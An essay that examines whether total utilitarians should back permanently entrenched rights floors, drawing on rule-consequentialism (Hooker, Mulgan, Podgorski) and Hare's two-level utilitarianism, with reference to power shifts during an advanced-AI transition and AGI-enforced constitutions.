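# Should total utilitarians support permanent rights guarantees? Rule-consequentialist and two-level arguments

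## What is being asked: utilitarianism, rights floors and permanence

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever exists. Rights have no weight of their own in that sum. A total utilitarian objects to torture because it makes lives go terribly, but would in principle have to accept it if enough well-being elsewhere depended on it. Even so, many utilitarians since John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century have defended firm rights, because they expect people to live better where society protects certain claims. The question here is whether that defence supports only rights that a parliament can rewrite next year, or also rights that no one can ever repeal. The difference matters most if someone proposes to make such guarantees permanent while advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is changing who holds economic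 and military power.

### The sum and the person

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists four commitments that all utilitarians share: one ought to promote value, only well-being has value in itself, a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever enjoys it, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. Total utilitarians also hold that adding a person with a good life raises the sum just as improving an existing life does.

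Eleven people could live under one of two arrangements, with their well-being measured in arbitrary units. In the first, one person is at level 8 and the other ten are at level 9, for a total of 98. In the second, the one person is at level 1 and the ten are at level 10, for a total of 101. A total utilitarian has to prefer the second, although one person loses most of their well-being so that ten comfortable people can be slightly more comfortable. This example scales down a table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), where 10,000 people lose out for the sake of 100,000. The entry grants that many readers would think the smaller total better.

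People are bothered by how badly off the one person is, though this is easy to mistake for a love of equality. If all eleven people lived at level 1, they would be perfectly equal, and hardly anyone wants that. Derek Parfit made the same point by imagining that we could make everyone's sight equal only by making everyone blind. A floor addresses the concern because it limits how low anyone may fall and leaves the rest of the distribution alone.

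The loss can also be total, as in a well-known thought experiment about a surgeon. Five patients will die without transplants, and a healthy man who comes in for a check-up has organs that would save all five. Since five lives outweigh one, the sum seems to favour killing him. Utilitarians usually reply that it would not in any real hospital. People would find out and avoid doctors out of fear, and more would die than the surgeon saved. The surgeon also couldn't be sure enough of the benefits to justify the risk. This is a good reply, and much of the case for rights floors builds on it. But it depends on facts about hospitals and how news spreads, and a critic can always describe a case where those facts are different.

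Uncertainty and population size make the problem worse. Utilitarians generally apply the sum to *expected* well-being, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives beats a 50% chance of saving 150, since the first saves 100 lives on average and the second 75. Total utilitarians also count people who do not exist yet, so a modest chance of a vast and happy future population can, in theory, outweigh nearly anything that happens to one person today.

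### Valuing a right for itself or for its effects

Brink (2023) explains in *Two Conceptions of Rights* that, on Mill's definition, someone has a right to a thing when she has a claim to it that society ought to protect, by law or by public opinion. Brink points out that non-utilitarians can accept this definition too. It leaves open why society ought to protect the claim, and philosophers have given two very different answers.

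One view is that people are owed protection. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, argued that my body and mind are parts of me, so it is fitting that I have the main say over what others do to them, whether or not this promotes human welfare overall. Robert Nozick called rights of this kind "side constraints" on the pursuit of good results. On his view, I may not violate one person's right even to prevent somebody else from committing several similar violations.

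The other answer, Mill's own, is that society should protect rights because doing so produces more well-being. If it stopped doing so, the reason for protecting them would be gone. Total utilitarians can give only this answer, so they must defend a rights floor entirely by its effects.

Both answers face familiar objections. Rights that people are simply owed can look too strong. Thomas Nagel, who defended that view, allowed that some evils are great enough to justify murdering or torturing an innocent person to prevent them. Rights that serve as tools can look too weak, because if framing an innocent man would prevent a deadly riot, there seems to be no reason to rule it out. The same encyclopedia entry raises a subtler problem. Predictions about which rights produce which consequences are so loose that a theorist can adjust them to support the rights she wanted in the first place, so anyone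 who finds that maximising well-being requires exactly those rights should probably recheck the reasoning.

Brink distinguishes absolute constraints, which no amount of good can justify breaking, from moderate ones, which give way once enough is at stake. A moderate constraint forbids a surgeon to kill one patient to save two but might allow a killing that saved a very large number. This distinction concerns how strong a right is, which people who argue about "inviolable" rights often confuse with how long it lasts. A parliament could ban torture without exception and lift the ban the following year by a simple majority, while an eternal clause could allow exceptions in emergencies.

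### The floor

A rights floor is a short list of guarantees below which no one covered may be pushed. The sample floor used throughout has five:

- survival: nobody may kill a covered person;
- freedom from torture;
- a minimum of resources, enough for food, shelter, health care and some room to live as one chooses;
- freedom of thought, including the freedom to change one's mind;
- a bar on forced alteration of body or mind, whether by surgery, drugs or some later technique.

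Freedom of thought is worth little without the fifth guarantee, because a ruler who could precisely change people's beliefs and preferences could leave them free to think while deciding what they thought. The think tank Forethought expects technologies that could make such changes, and its essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a future dictatorship that needs no secret police because its citizens were designed to approve of it.

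Most items on the list require others only to refrain from doing something. The minimum of resources is different because somebody has to provide it, and it accounts for most of the burden of a floor, which a later section discusses. Whom the floor should cover is also unsettled. Utilitarians count well-being regardless of nationality, date of birth or species, so for them a floor that covers only the human beings alive at a particular moment is already a compromise.

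The list resembles the familiar catalogue of human rights, but its justification is different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* describes a doctrine under which these rights are valid whether or not any law recognises them, and no state can legitimately opt out of them permanently. Lasting moral validity is part of that doctrine, whereas a total utilitarian has to argue for it, because for her the right depends on facts that may change.

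### How hard a guarantee is to undo

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, and it comes in degrees. An ordinary statute is not entrenched, because the majority that passed it, or the next one, can repeal it. A supermajority requirement makes change harder. In the United States, a constitutional amendment ordinarily needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law goes further, since Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity in Article 1.

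Even an unamendable clause depends on the survival of the state, and a promise to preserve something may do little to bind later lawmakers. The terms of the 1707 union between England and Scotland expressly preserved Scottish landowners' hereditary private courts, but Parliament abolished them about forty years later.

The most permanent arrangement on this scale does not exist yet. Forethought describes how a constitution could enforce itself after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work people do. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants to fix a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the text and to pursue its enforcement. It then puts the AGI in charge of law enforcement and the military, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution directly. It stores copies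 of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what the system has learned, in several places so that no single disaster can destroy the AGI. Later versions may drift as they learn, so the dominant power periodically reloads the original to check them. The essay compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Two rival countries could run a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty.

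All of this assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and confirm that it has kept that goal, which nobody can reliably do at present. If they learn how, the guarantee would be permanent in the full sense, with no lawful or practical way to repeal it. The German clause rules out repeal by amendment, but a revolution or conquest could still end it.

### What a defender of permanence has to show

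Showing that a society with the five guarantees can expect more well-being than one without them supports having those rights, but it does not show that repealing them should be difficult. That requires a further claim, either that mistaken repeals would do more harm than justified ones would do good, or that people living now will behave better if they know repeal is hard. To defend permanent entrenchment, this claim must hold for every later generation, including those that know far more than we do and face choices nobody has thought of.

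The ban on forced alteration looks like an excellent rule today. But in five hundred years, an infection might make its carriers violent and unable to consent to the treatment that would cure them. A society that could amend its floor might add a narrow exception, but one whose machines enforced the original wording could not, however many people died. Someone can therefore think the rule is wise, and even that it should be protected from hasty majorities, without wanting to make it permanent.

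So there are three options to compare:

1. No floor. Those in power protect people whenever protection maximises expected well-being, and not otherwise.
2. A revisable floor. The five guarantees hold, perhaps behind supermajorities and long delays, but a lawful way to change them remains open.
3. A permanent floor. The guarantees hold and nobody, however numerous or well informed, has a way to remove them.

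Three arguments favour some kind of floor. The argument from error is that people who decide case by case whether to override someone's rights will often decide wrongly, because they are poorly informed or biased in their own favour, so a fixed rule does better. The argument from trust is that people cooperate more readily with those they know will not recalculate whether to respect their rights. The argument from conflict is that a group about to lose power may fight to keep it unless it can count on decent treatment afterwards.

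The opposing worry is that a floor, especially a permanent one, could block uses of resources that would produce astronomically more well-being. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) uses illustrative figures close to his own views: an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and, if it does, a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. On those figures, raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival this century, so adopting a permanent rule that moved the 10% a couple of points in either direction would be among the most consequential things anyone ever did.

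MacAskill also thinks that people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing now to a particular vision would be a great mistake. This is a reason to avoid permanent commitments in general, though perhaps a weaker objection to a rights floor than to a detailed plan for the future. A guarantee that nobody will be tortured leaves a great many futures open, though a guaranteed share of all resources might leave far fewer.

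### Why the transition

The transition is the period in which advanced AI quickly shifts economic and military power between groups. The question is pressing then partly because groups that might want a rights floor could lose the means to insist on one. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford economics paper, examines the possibility that AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome, and allows that AI might equally bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Space could also concentrate power. A country or company with a temporary technological lead might seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, which could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and become permanently stronger than everyone else without attacking anyone.

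The other reason is that permanence may become possible in this period. Forethought's essay estimates that the expected variance of the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is one author's judgement of how much could be settled within a lifetime, not a measurement.

It may also be hard to tell, at the time, which option people have chosen, because short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years can use those years to acquire the means to stay secure for fifty. Similarly, a floor that its drafters meant to revisit could become permanent without anyone having argued for permanence, if the people it suited gained control of the procedure for revising it.

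## Rule-consequentialism: rights as the rules it is best for everyone to accept

A total utilitarian who wants a rights floor has to explain why people should respect it when ignoring it would raise the sum of well-being. In 1712 the Irish philosopher George Berkeley answered that we should choose rules that serve the good of mankind, but that once we have them, "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

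Defenders of the modern version, rule-consequentialism, hold that an act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results. Act-consequentialists hold instead that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have had better results. The two views differ over a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one. An act-consequentialist has to ask what this killing would lead to, while a rule-consequentialist asks what would happen if people generally accepted a rule that let surgeons do such things. The rule-consequentialist's answer therefore doesn't change if this surgeon is sure that nobody will find out.

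### From Mill to Hooker

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that when we call an act wrong, we mean that the person deserves some kind of punishment for it, if only from their own conscience. Scholars disagree about whether Mill was a rule-consequentialist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his remark to argue that if wrong acts are always blameworthy, wrongness must depend on the results people could reasonably expect from a rule rather than its actual results. The reason is that nobody deserves blame for following a rule whose bad effects nobody could foresee.

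In the twentieth century the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Richard Brandt tried to find the best rules by imagining an agreement. Harsanyi asked which rules people would choose if they knew nothing specific about themselves and so could not favour their own position. Brandt's choosers knew who they were, but had full information, a normal mixture of selfish and unselfish concerns, and roughly equal bargaining power, which people living through the transition could not count on.

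The version that most philosophers now discuss comes from Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Driver (2002), in *Ideal Code, Real World*, a review of the book, quotes his formulation in full. An act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code with the highest expected value in terms of well-being, where:

- the code's value is what we could expect if the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it;
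- the well-being of the worst off has some priority;
- all the costs of getting people to internalise the code count against it;
- if several codes tie for first place, the one closest to conventional morality wins.

People have internalised a rule when they are disposed to follow it, feel guilty about breaking it and resent others who break it. The tie-break reflects the view that social changes regularly have unexpected effects, most of which seem to be bad.

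A strict total utilitarian would give no extra weight to the worst off. Suppose the two arrangements for eleven people described earlier result from two codes, a gentler one that keeps everyone at level 8 or 9 and a harsher one that leaves one person at level 1. If the worst-off person's well-being counts double, the gentler code scores higher, 106 to 102, but if everyone's well-being counts equally, the harsher code does. Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, gives a larger example with the same reversal and calls the choice between the two ways of counting unresolved.

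A total utilitarian can't leave it unresolved, so her ideal code may protect the worst off less than Hooker's does. But resources usually do more good for people who have few of them, since a first winter coat helps far more than a tenth. That supports the guaranteed minimum of resources without any special weighting, though it helps much less with the other four guarantees. *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity* (Mulgan 2009) drops the priority clause from Hooker's formula and judges codes by total well-being, so its version is the closest to what she needs.

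### What it costs to teach a code

Early rule-consequentialists compared worlds in which people complied with different codes. Most now ask what would happen if people accepted them, because accepting a rule can affect lives without changing anyone's conduct. People who know that their neighbours accept a ban on torture can stop worrying about torture. Acceptance can also do harm. Getting everyone to accept a rule that they must always maximise the good impartially might require weakening their love for their friends and children until they cared no more for them than for strangers. Hooker doubts that a world of people with weak feelings about everything would be happy.

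The burden of teaching a code also counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a simple and undemanding code, A, with a more complicated and demanding one, B. Once people have accepted them, A is worth *n* and B is worth *n* + 5. But getting a new generation to internalise a code lowers its value by 1 for A and by 7 for B, which leaves A with *n* − 1 and B with *n* − 2. A is therefore the better code, although B would be better if neither had to be taught.

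The calculation assumes that the code is taught to children who have not yet learned any moral code. If it were taught to adults, existing prejudices would count in their own favour. A society that had brought everyone up to think that women should obey men would find an equal code hard to adopt, and rule-consequentialists would have to count that difficulty against equality. Critics ask who would teach the children. Either the teachers already accept the ideal code, and someone has to explain how they learned it, or they don't, and the calculation leaves out their own difficulty in learning it. Nobody seems to have a fully satisfying answer.

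Hooker takes "the overwhelming majority" to mean about 90%. He doesn't use 100% because, if everyone kept the rules, rules about punishment would be a burden to teach and would achieve nothing, so the best code would have none. A rights floor needs some. But whether 90% acceptance is enough depends heavily on who the other 10% are. Podgorski (2018), in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, gives the example of a rule that the wealthiest tenth should donate half their income. If the wealthiest are the tenth who reject it, 90% acceptance achieves nothing. Similarly, police can deal with people who reject a rights floor if they are scattered through society, but if they command the army, everyone else's support may achieve very little.

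### Deriving a right

The fifth guarantee on the sample floor, the bar on forced alteration of body or mind, shows how the method works. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined that eye transplants had become safe and easy, and that the state ran a lottery whose losers each had to give one eye to a blind person. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's Ideal Code and the Sacrifice Problem*, uses this example against Hooker and reports that Hooker replied by comparing the effects of accepting each of two rules.

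One candidate is a bodily right, under which nobody may take part of a person's body without consent, and another is the lottery. A third rule, letting any surgeon take an eye whenever it would do more good, would frighten people at least as much as the lottery and be easier to abuse. Accepting the lottery would give blind people their sight, and everyone would know that an eye was available if they ever needed one. But the losers would each lose an eye, healthy people would worry that they might be next, and children would have to learn to accept all this.

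Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has ten million people, 10,000 of them blind. Sight is worth 20 units of well-being to a blind person, and losing one eye takes 5 from a donor, so each transplant adds a net 15 and the whole scheme adds 150,000. Suppose also that unease about living under the lottery takes 0.02 units from each person, or 200,000 in total. If the burden of teaching the lottery cancels out the comfort of knowing that an eye is available, total well-being is 50,000 units higher with the bodily right, so the ideal code includes it.

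This argument derives the right without assuming that people own their bodies, but the result depends on how much unease the lottery causes. If the unease were 0.01 units per person, the lottery would come out ahead by the same 50,000. Hooker is surely right that a code forbidding murder and torture would do more good than a code with no such prohibitions. It is harder to show that any right in the floor would do more good than a prohibition with one carefully chosen exception.

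Lawlor proposes such a rival, in which the state replaces the lottery by choosing a small group as donors, or even breeding people for the purpose, so that everyone else could feel safe. Suppose 10,000 chosen donors each lose 5 units from losing an eye and another 10 from growing up marked for it. The donors lose 150,000 units in total, the blind gain 200,000, and most of the general unease is gone, so the scheme now does better than the bodily right by 50,000. Hooker's priority for the worst off may not change this, because the blind could be worse off than the donors. Lawlor also imagines a higher-stakes case, in which the state takes hearts and livers from people who have had long, full lives and gives them to people who would otherwise die young.

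Lawlor admits that his argument is "far from conclusive", because it is unclear which way the full calculation would go. A total utilitarian could reply that people would not feel safe for long in a society that had learned to treat some of its members as spare parts. But her case for rights would then depend on a prediction that mistreating a few people alarms the rest, so it is weakest for a small, isolated group whom nobody else identifies with. A group that has just lost its power in the transition could easily be in that position. Lawlor also thinks we shouldn't need a cost-benefit analysis to rule out breeding donors, and Hooker concedes that many people will find the idea of running one counter-intuitive.

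### Rules that change how many people exist

The bred donors would not otherwise have existed, so if their lives were still worth living, a total utilitarian has to count those lives as a gain. A code that led people to have the same number of ordinary children would do even better, so this doesn't favour breeding donors. But it does mean her choice of code depends partly on how many people each code brings into existence.

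Suppose one code leads to a population of ten billion with an average well-being of 8, and another to fifteen billion with an average of 6. The totals are 80 billion and 90 billion, so a total utilitarian prefers the second code, while someone who ranks outcomes by average well-being prefers the first. The codes might differ only in their rules about having children, or in how much they guarantee to each child. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) traces the total view to Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) and calls it one of the mistakes Sidgwick introduced into utilitarianism.

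This matters for rights because a total utilitarian seems to have a reason to make people have children. Mulgan argues that rule-consequentialists can avoid this conclusion even if they count total well-being. He borrows an example from Hooker, whose nephew says he will never have children. If everyone refused, humanity would die out, but the relevant question is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to refuse. Plenty of people would have children anyway, so the code needs no duty to reproduce. Mulgan adds that things generally go better when people make such major decisions for themselves.

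He acknowledges that his argument holds only if people who are free to choose will have neither far too many children nor far too few. A modest shortfall in births may not matter to someone who ranks outcomes by average well-being, but a total utilitarian who thinks the best population is enormous will find it much harder to say that free choices bring us close enough to it.

### New generations and artificial agents

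Hooker's formula refers to "each new generation", but a footnote to *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* excludes generations that come after any development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to internalise. His ideal code is therefore the best one for people who learn roughly as we do, and he makes no claim about anyone else. The formula gives less support to permanent rights than its wording might suggest.

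Advanced AI could easily be such a development. Once a developer has trained one system to follow a code, copying it takes almost no further work, while every human child has to be taught from the beginning. In the encyclopedia's example, code B overtakes code A as soon as both teaching costs fall by slightly more than a sixth, and if teaching were free, B would lead by the full 5. Developers can't yet reliably give a system exactly the code they intend, so for now the cost of teaching machines may be higher than it looks. Mulgan imagines "perfect utilitarian calculating machines" that would do best with no rules except to maximise the good. He counts it as a strength of rule-consequentialism that the best code depends on what its followers are like, and he says that if we learned we had been wrong about human nature, we should change our moral views accordingly.

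However, the case for the bodily right rests on how uneasy healthy people would be without it, not on how hard surgeons find it to learn complicated rules. Even if rules became easier to teach, the people this right protects would still be afraid of losing an eye to a machine. The guarantees on the floor should therefore outlast a change in who follows the rules better than, say, a limit on how much we must give to strangers, which depends largely on how hard it is to teach people to be impartial.

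So rule-consequentialists have grounds to expect that the floor will stay in the ideal code for a long time, but this does not justify making it impossible to repeal. If a later generation would do better with a different rule, the same reasoning that supports the guarantee for us would support the other rule for them. A defender of permanence could answer that "nobody may ever repeal this" is itself a rule whose acceptance we can assess, and that it might reassure people more than the guarantee alone. That is a fair point, but the rule would have to do better than a slow and difficult repeal procedure, which might reassure people nearly as much while allowing them to correct mistakes. Mulgan prefers to teach the next generation general rules that leave room for judgement, because we know so little about the dilemmas they will face.

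### Collapse

If rules are easy to teach, rule-consequentialism also faces an old objection, which the philosopher David Lyons developed in the 1960s. Suppose that in some case stealing would do more good than not stealing. A rule against stealing that makes an exception for that case seems better than one that doesn't. If we add an exception for every such case, the code ends up allowing exactly what act-consequentialism allows.

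Hooker replies that a code full of exceptions would work badly among real people. It would take too long to teach, and people could not rely on one another if they knew that others were always ready to make exceptions. The encyclopedia adds that every exception tempts people to convince themselves that it applies to them. An artificial agent might be able to learn a million exceptions and feel no such temptation. The case for simple rules would then depend mainly on whether the humans around it could be confident about what it would do. Mulgan grants that rule-consequentialism does collapse in some possible worlds, and that only facts about human beings prevent this in ours.

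Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan showed that act- and rule-consequentialism can have different implications even for perfect agents. Suppose two neighbouring countries are deciding whether to disarm. The result is worth 10 if both disarm, 6 if both stay armed, and 0 if only one disarms. When both are armed, neither can improve matters by disarming alone, so both are acting rightly by act-consequentialist standards. A rule-consequentialist compares whole patterns of behaviour and can say that the best rule is for both to disarm. But a country that follows this rule while its neighbour stays armed brings about the worst result.

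### When the ideal code suits another world

Derek Parfit called this the ideal world objection. Pacifism would be wonderful if everyone accepted it, but it leaves people defenceless when some don't. If we judge codes only by the results of full compliance, the rule "never use violence unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can" does as well as pacifism, because nobody would use violence first. Hooker's 90% figure is meant to deal with this, since it allows for a violent minority who don't accept the code.

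Podgorski argues that choosing a more realistic percentage doesn't help, because codes would still be judged by their effects in a world other than ours. He imagines a device that will produce endless happiness if 90% of people accept an unconditional duty to do a jumping jack at noon. A second device will destroy the universe if anyone does a noon jumping jack while fewer than 90% accept the duty. The best code at 90% acceptance requires the jumping jacks, but hardly anyone in our world accepts this duty, so following that code would destroy the universe. An exception for disasters would not help, because the first device responds only to acceptance of a duty without exceptions. Podgorski also describes Gideon Rosen's gremlin, which will wreak havoc if everyone ever accepts the same rule. We have no prospect of universal agreement, so the gremlin should not affect what we ought to do, yet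 it greatly affects which rules are best according to a theory that judges them by what would happen if everyone accepted them.

Other versions of the theory judge a code by its average results across all levels of compliance, or require it to have the best results at every level. Podgorski poses a dilemma for these versions. If the results of one person following a rule on one occasion can decide which code is best, then "follow the code, except here, where you should do whatever is best" will always beat the original code, and rule-consequentialism collapses into act-consequentialism after all. If they can't, results in worlds that nobody can bring about may outweigh a catastrophe in the actual world.

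One reply is to judge codes only in normal worlds, without such devices. Podgorski finds this ad hoc, and points out that universal pacifism already behaves like a mild version of the first device. Caleb Perl proposes judging a rule only by the actual effects of the acts it permits. Richard Yetter Chappell objects, in *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2022), that a rule permitting both good and terrible acts would then look fine as long as people had so far done only the good ones. Rival theories have the same difficulty, including a version of Kant's ethics and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, according to Rumbold's *The ideal worlds objection* (2024).

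When not everyone follows a rights floor, the harm from following it depends on the guarantee. If I refrain from torturing people, they benefit whether or not anyone else refrains, so most of the floor is as good a guide in our world as in one where nearly everyone accepts it. The minimum of resources is a less reliable guide, because a contribution that would be enough if everyone gave may achieve little when few do. A rule that tells a group to give up its weapons and rely on the floor is the most dangerous because, like pacifism, it leaves people defenseless against those who don't comply.

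### Following a rule when breaking it would do more good

J. J. C. Smart, an act-utilitarian, called it rule worship to keep to a rule when one can see that breaking it would do more good. Hooker's code has a disaster clause that requires people to break other rules when necessary to prevent disaster, so the charge applies only when less is at stake. But someone who refuses to break the floor may still leave in place a good deal of suffering that falls short of a disaster.

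Critics argue that if the whole point of the rules is to produce good results, it is incoherent to follow them when we know that they won't. Hooker answers by describing a woman called Sue, who wants to act in ways she can defend impartially rather than to maximise the good. She believes that following impartially justified rules is such a way, and that rule-consequentialism is the best account of which rules those are. These beliefs are consistent. Hooker's main argument for the theory is that it fits our firmest moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives them an impartial justification, so it doesn't start from the aim of maximising the good either.

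This defends Sue well, but it helps a total utilitarian much less, because she values rights only for their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker's reply looks weaker when the argument for rule-consequentialism starts from a commitment to judging things by their consequences, as hers does. She can explain why it is good for people to accept the floor, and why she should teach it to her children and vote for it. But if she knew that breaking it once would raise total welfare, even after counting every effect on trust and on her own character, none of this would give her a reason to keep it.

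Chappell imagines a demon who threatens to torture everyone unless people come to approve of torturing puppies, but who doesn't care whether anyone does it. The code with the best results would then include approval of the practice, so torturing a puppy would be permissible on Hooker's theory even though it would help nobody. Chappell concludes that a reason to accept a rule need not be a reason to act on it. He would rather keep the act-consequentialist account of what makes an act right and treat rules as the best practical guide to acting well.

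## Two-level utilitarianism: rights that bind in practice but not in theory

Chappell prefers to let results decide which act is right and to use rules as a practical guide. R. M. Hare worked out a similar position, two-level utilitarianism, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). It suits a total utilitarian better than Hooker's theory does, because she never has to say that the act with the best results was wrong. But she has to rely on rights that she knows are merely useful.

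### The archangel and the prole

Hare distinguished two kinds of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person imagines being in the position of everyone her choice affects, one after another, and picks whatever does best for all of them taken together. Hare believed that the meaning of "ought" commits us to this. If I say that I ought to do something to you, I have to accept that someone ought to do it to me in an exactly similar situation with our positions reversed. At the intuitive level, a person applies fairly simple principles that she learned while growing up, such as keeping promises and not lying. (Hare counted satisfied preferences rather than well-being, but the difference matters little here.)

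Hare named an ideal thinker for each level. The archangel knows everything, thinks extremely fast and favours nobody, so it can work out each decision from scratch. The prole can do none of this and lives by principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, these are two roles rather than social castes, and each of us learns to switch between them.

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, compares living without learned principles to forgetting how to drive and having to decide at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. Principles have to be simple because people can't learn very complicated ones, and general because no two situations are exactly alike. People under pressure also "cook" their reasoning, and can easily persuade themselves that a lie will do them a great deal of good and others very little harm.

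Hare refused to call these principles rules of thumb because a decent person who breaks a moral principle feels compunction even when she is sure that she is right, while a navigator who drops a rule of thumb feels none. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies, knowing that he ought to, but he still feels guilty and says he would be a morally worse man if he didn't.

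Hare thought we should move to the critical level when principles conflict, when a case is so unusual that they may not fit it, and when we are choosing which principles to adopt or teach. He chose principles by their acceptance utility, the good that comes from people accepting them, as most rule-consequentialists now do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. If everyone applied it honestly, it might do more good than a flat ban. But a habitual seducer would convince himself that every marriage he took an interest in was breaking up, so the ban may be the better principle to teach.

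### Right acts and good people

As Munzer (1984) observes in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, Hare's reasons for having principles are largely those of a rule-consequentialist, namely that people are biased and short of time. The two theories disagree when the best principle doesn't recommend the best act. Hooker holds that breaking the ideal code is wrong, while Hare holds that the best act is still right and that the principle is only our best chance of finding it.

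Hare discussed a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. You have escaped from a burning plane and have time to go back for either your son or a distinguished surgeon, who could save many of the injured. If the surgeon would save them, rescuing him is the right act. Hare replied that you would hardly ever know enough to be sure, and that you would probably rescue your son anyway, because you had rightly learned to put such loyalties first. So someone can have the character a utilitarian would want her to have, and do the wrong thing because of it.

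Similarly, suppose an interrogator refuses to torture a prisoner when torture would have prevented more suffering than it caused, but would not have averted a disaster. A rule-consequentialist can say that she acted rightly. A two-level utilitarian has to say that she acted wrongly, but that we should keep raising people to act as she did. These judgements are consistent, since one is about an act and the other is about how to raise people, but they would be uncomfortable to explain to the interrogator.

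Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, accepted most of the practical case. He agreed that it is much better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to be willing to consider it case by case, and he thought Hare's utilitarianism was very unlikely to justify obvious atrocities in practice. But he doubted that the theory explains what is wrong with them. When I refuse to betray someone who trusted me, my reason seems to come from that person and our history. On Hare's view this is a kind of illusion, and the real reason is that the world goes better if people are inflexibly loyal.

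### Equal concern and unequal protection

A right often lets one person's smaller interest override another's larger one, which looks odd in a theory that gives everyone's interests equal weight. Hare addressed this in his 1984 reply to J. L. Mackie, who thought morality should start from rights. Hare imagines that Tom intensely desires Ann, who only slightly prefers to turn him down. A law that protects her refusal gives her interest more weight than his.

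This example badly underrates what it would be like for Ann to be forced, but others make the same point. Suppose a man is tormented by his neighbour's religion, which she holds only lightly. Giving it up would cost her 1 unit of well-being and spare him 10. Someone who cared equally about these two people, and considered nothing else, would make her give it up for a net gain of 9. But a law has to cover everyone. Suppose there are 100 such pairs of neighbours, and in 95 of them the believer is devout and would lose 50. If officials could override a believer whenever her neighbour's distress was greater than her loss, and never made a mistake, they would gain 9 in each of the other five cases, or 45 in total. Each time they mistook a devout believer for a lukewarm one, they would lose 40. Two mistakes would more than wipe out the gain, even without counting the anxiety of the other believers.

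A critical thinker with equal concern for all 200 people would therefore give every believer a right to keep her religion, including the woman who hardly cares about it. Hare's reply to Mackie describes the result as "prima facie principles, some of them entrenching prima facie rights". A prima facie right is one that holds unless something overrides it. Hare means that these rights are entrenched in people's habits of thought, where strong reluctance protects them but doesn't make them immovable. This protection is much weaker than a guarantee that nobody can ever repeal.

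### Mackie's objections

Mackie, in *Rights, Utility, and Universalization*, conceded that Hare's two levels answer most of the stock objections to utilitarianism. He also gave another reason for firm principles, which is that people may treat a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones that look similar. But when principles don't settle a question, Hare relied on total preference satisfaction, while Mackie wanted rights at the critical level too, starting from the idea that everyone should have "a fair go". When these basic rights conflicted, he would weigh them against one another and try not to infringe one person's more than another's.

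Mackie's first objection accepts Hare's method but disputes the result. If I have to imagine being everyone in turn, I might want each person to have a tolerable life rather than want the greatest total. Mackie compares this to a young adult planning her life, who might reasonably refuse any long stretch of misery, even if great happiness at other times would make up for it. The point seems even stronger when the misery and the happiness belong to different people. My own past happiness is some comfort to me when I am miserable, but Jones's happiness doesn't make Smith's misery any easier for Smith to bear.

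Hare answered that he gives equal weight to equal preferences, as a fair judge does with the parties to a lawsuit, and that this doesn't blur people together. If the young adult refuses the miserable stretch, he said, she must think the misery outweighs the later happiness, so the happiness doesn't compensate for it. If she is wrong about that, she is being imprudent. I doubt this would have satisfied Mackie, and he had a case. Hare defines prudence as maximising the total over a life, so someone who weighs everything accurately and still refuses the trade counts as imprudent by definition, but whether she would be making a mistake is what he and Mackie disagree about. Richards (1988), in *Prescriptivism, Constructivism, and Rights*, sides with Mackie and argues that limits on adding up people's interests belong to critical morality itself.

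Mackie also denied that the meaning of moral words could settle any of this, since we could always use them differently. Hare's fallback argument was that raising a child to think morally serves the child's own interests. Mackie replied that this would support ordinary morality directly, and would give us no reason to turn to utilitarian calculation when ordinary morality fails to guide us. He added that a child born into a slave-owning aristocracy might do best by learning to treat slaves reasonably well without challenging slavery. Hare thought, optimistically, that if reform was a real possibility, the society was probably already unstable, and its privileged members would do well to support a change. Someone who is already a total utilitarian needn't settle this dispute, since she doesn't rely on the meaning of words or on self-interest to justify her view.

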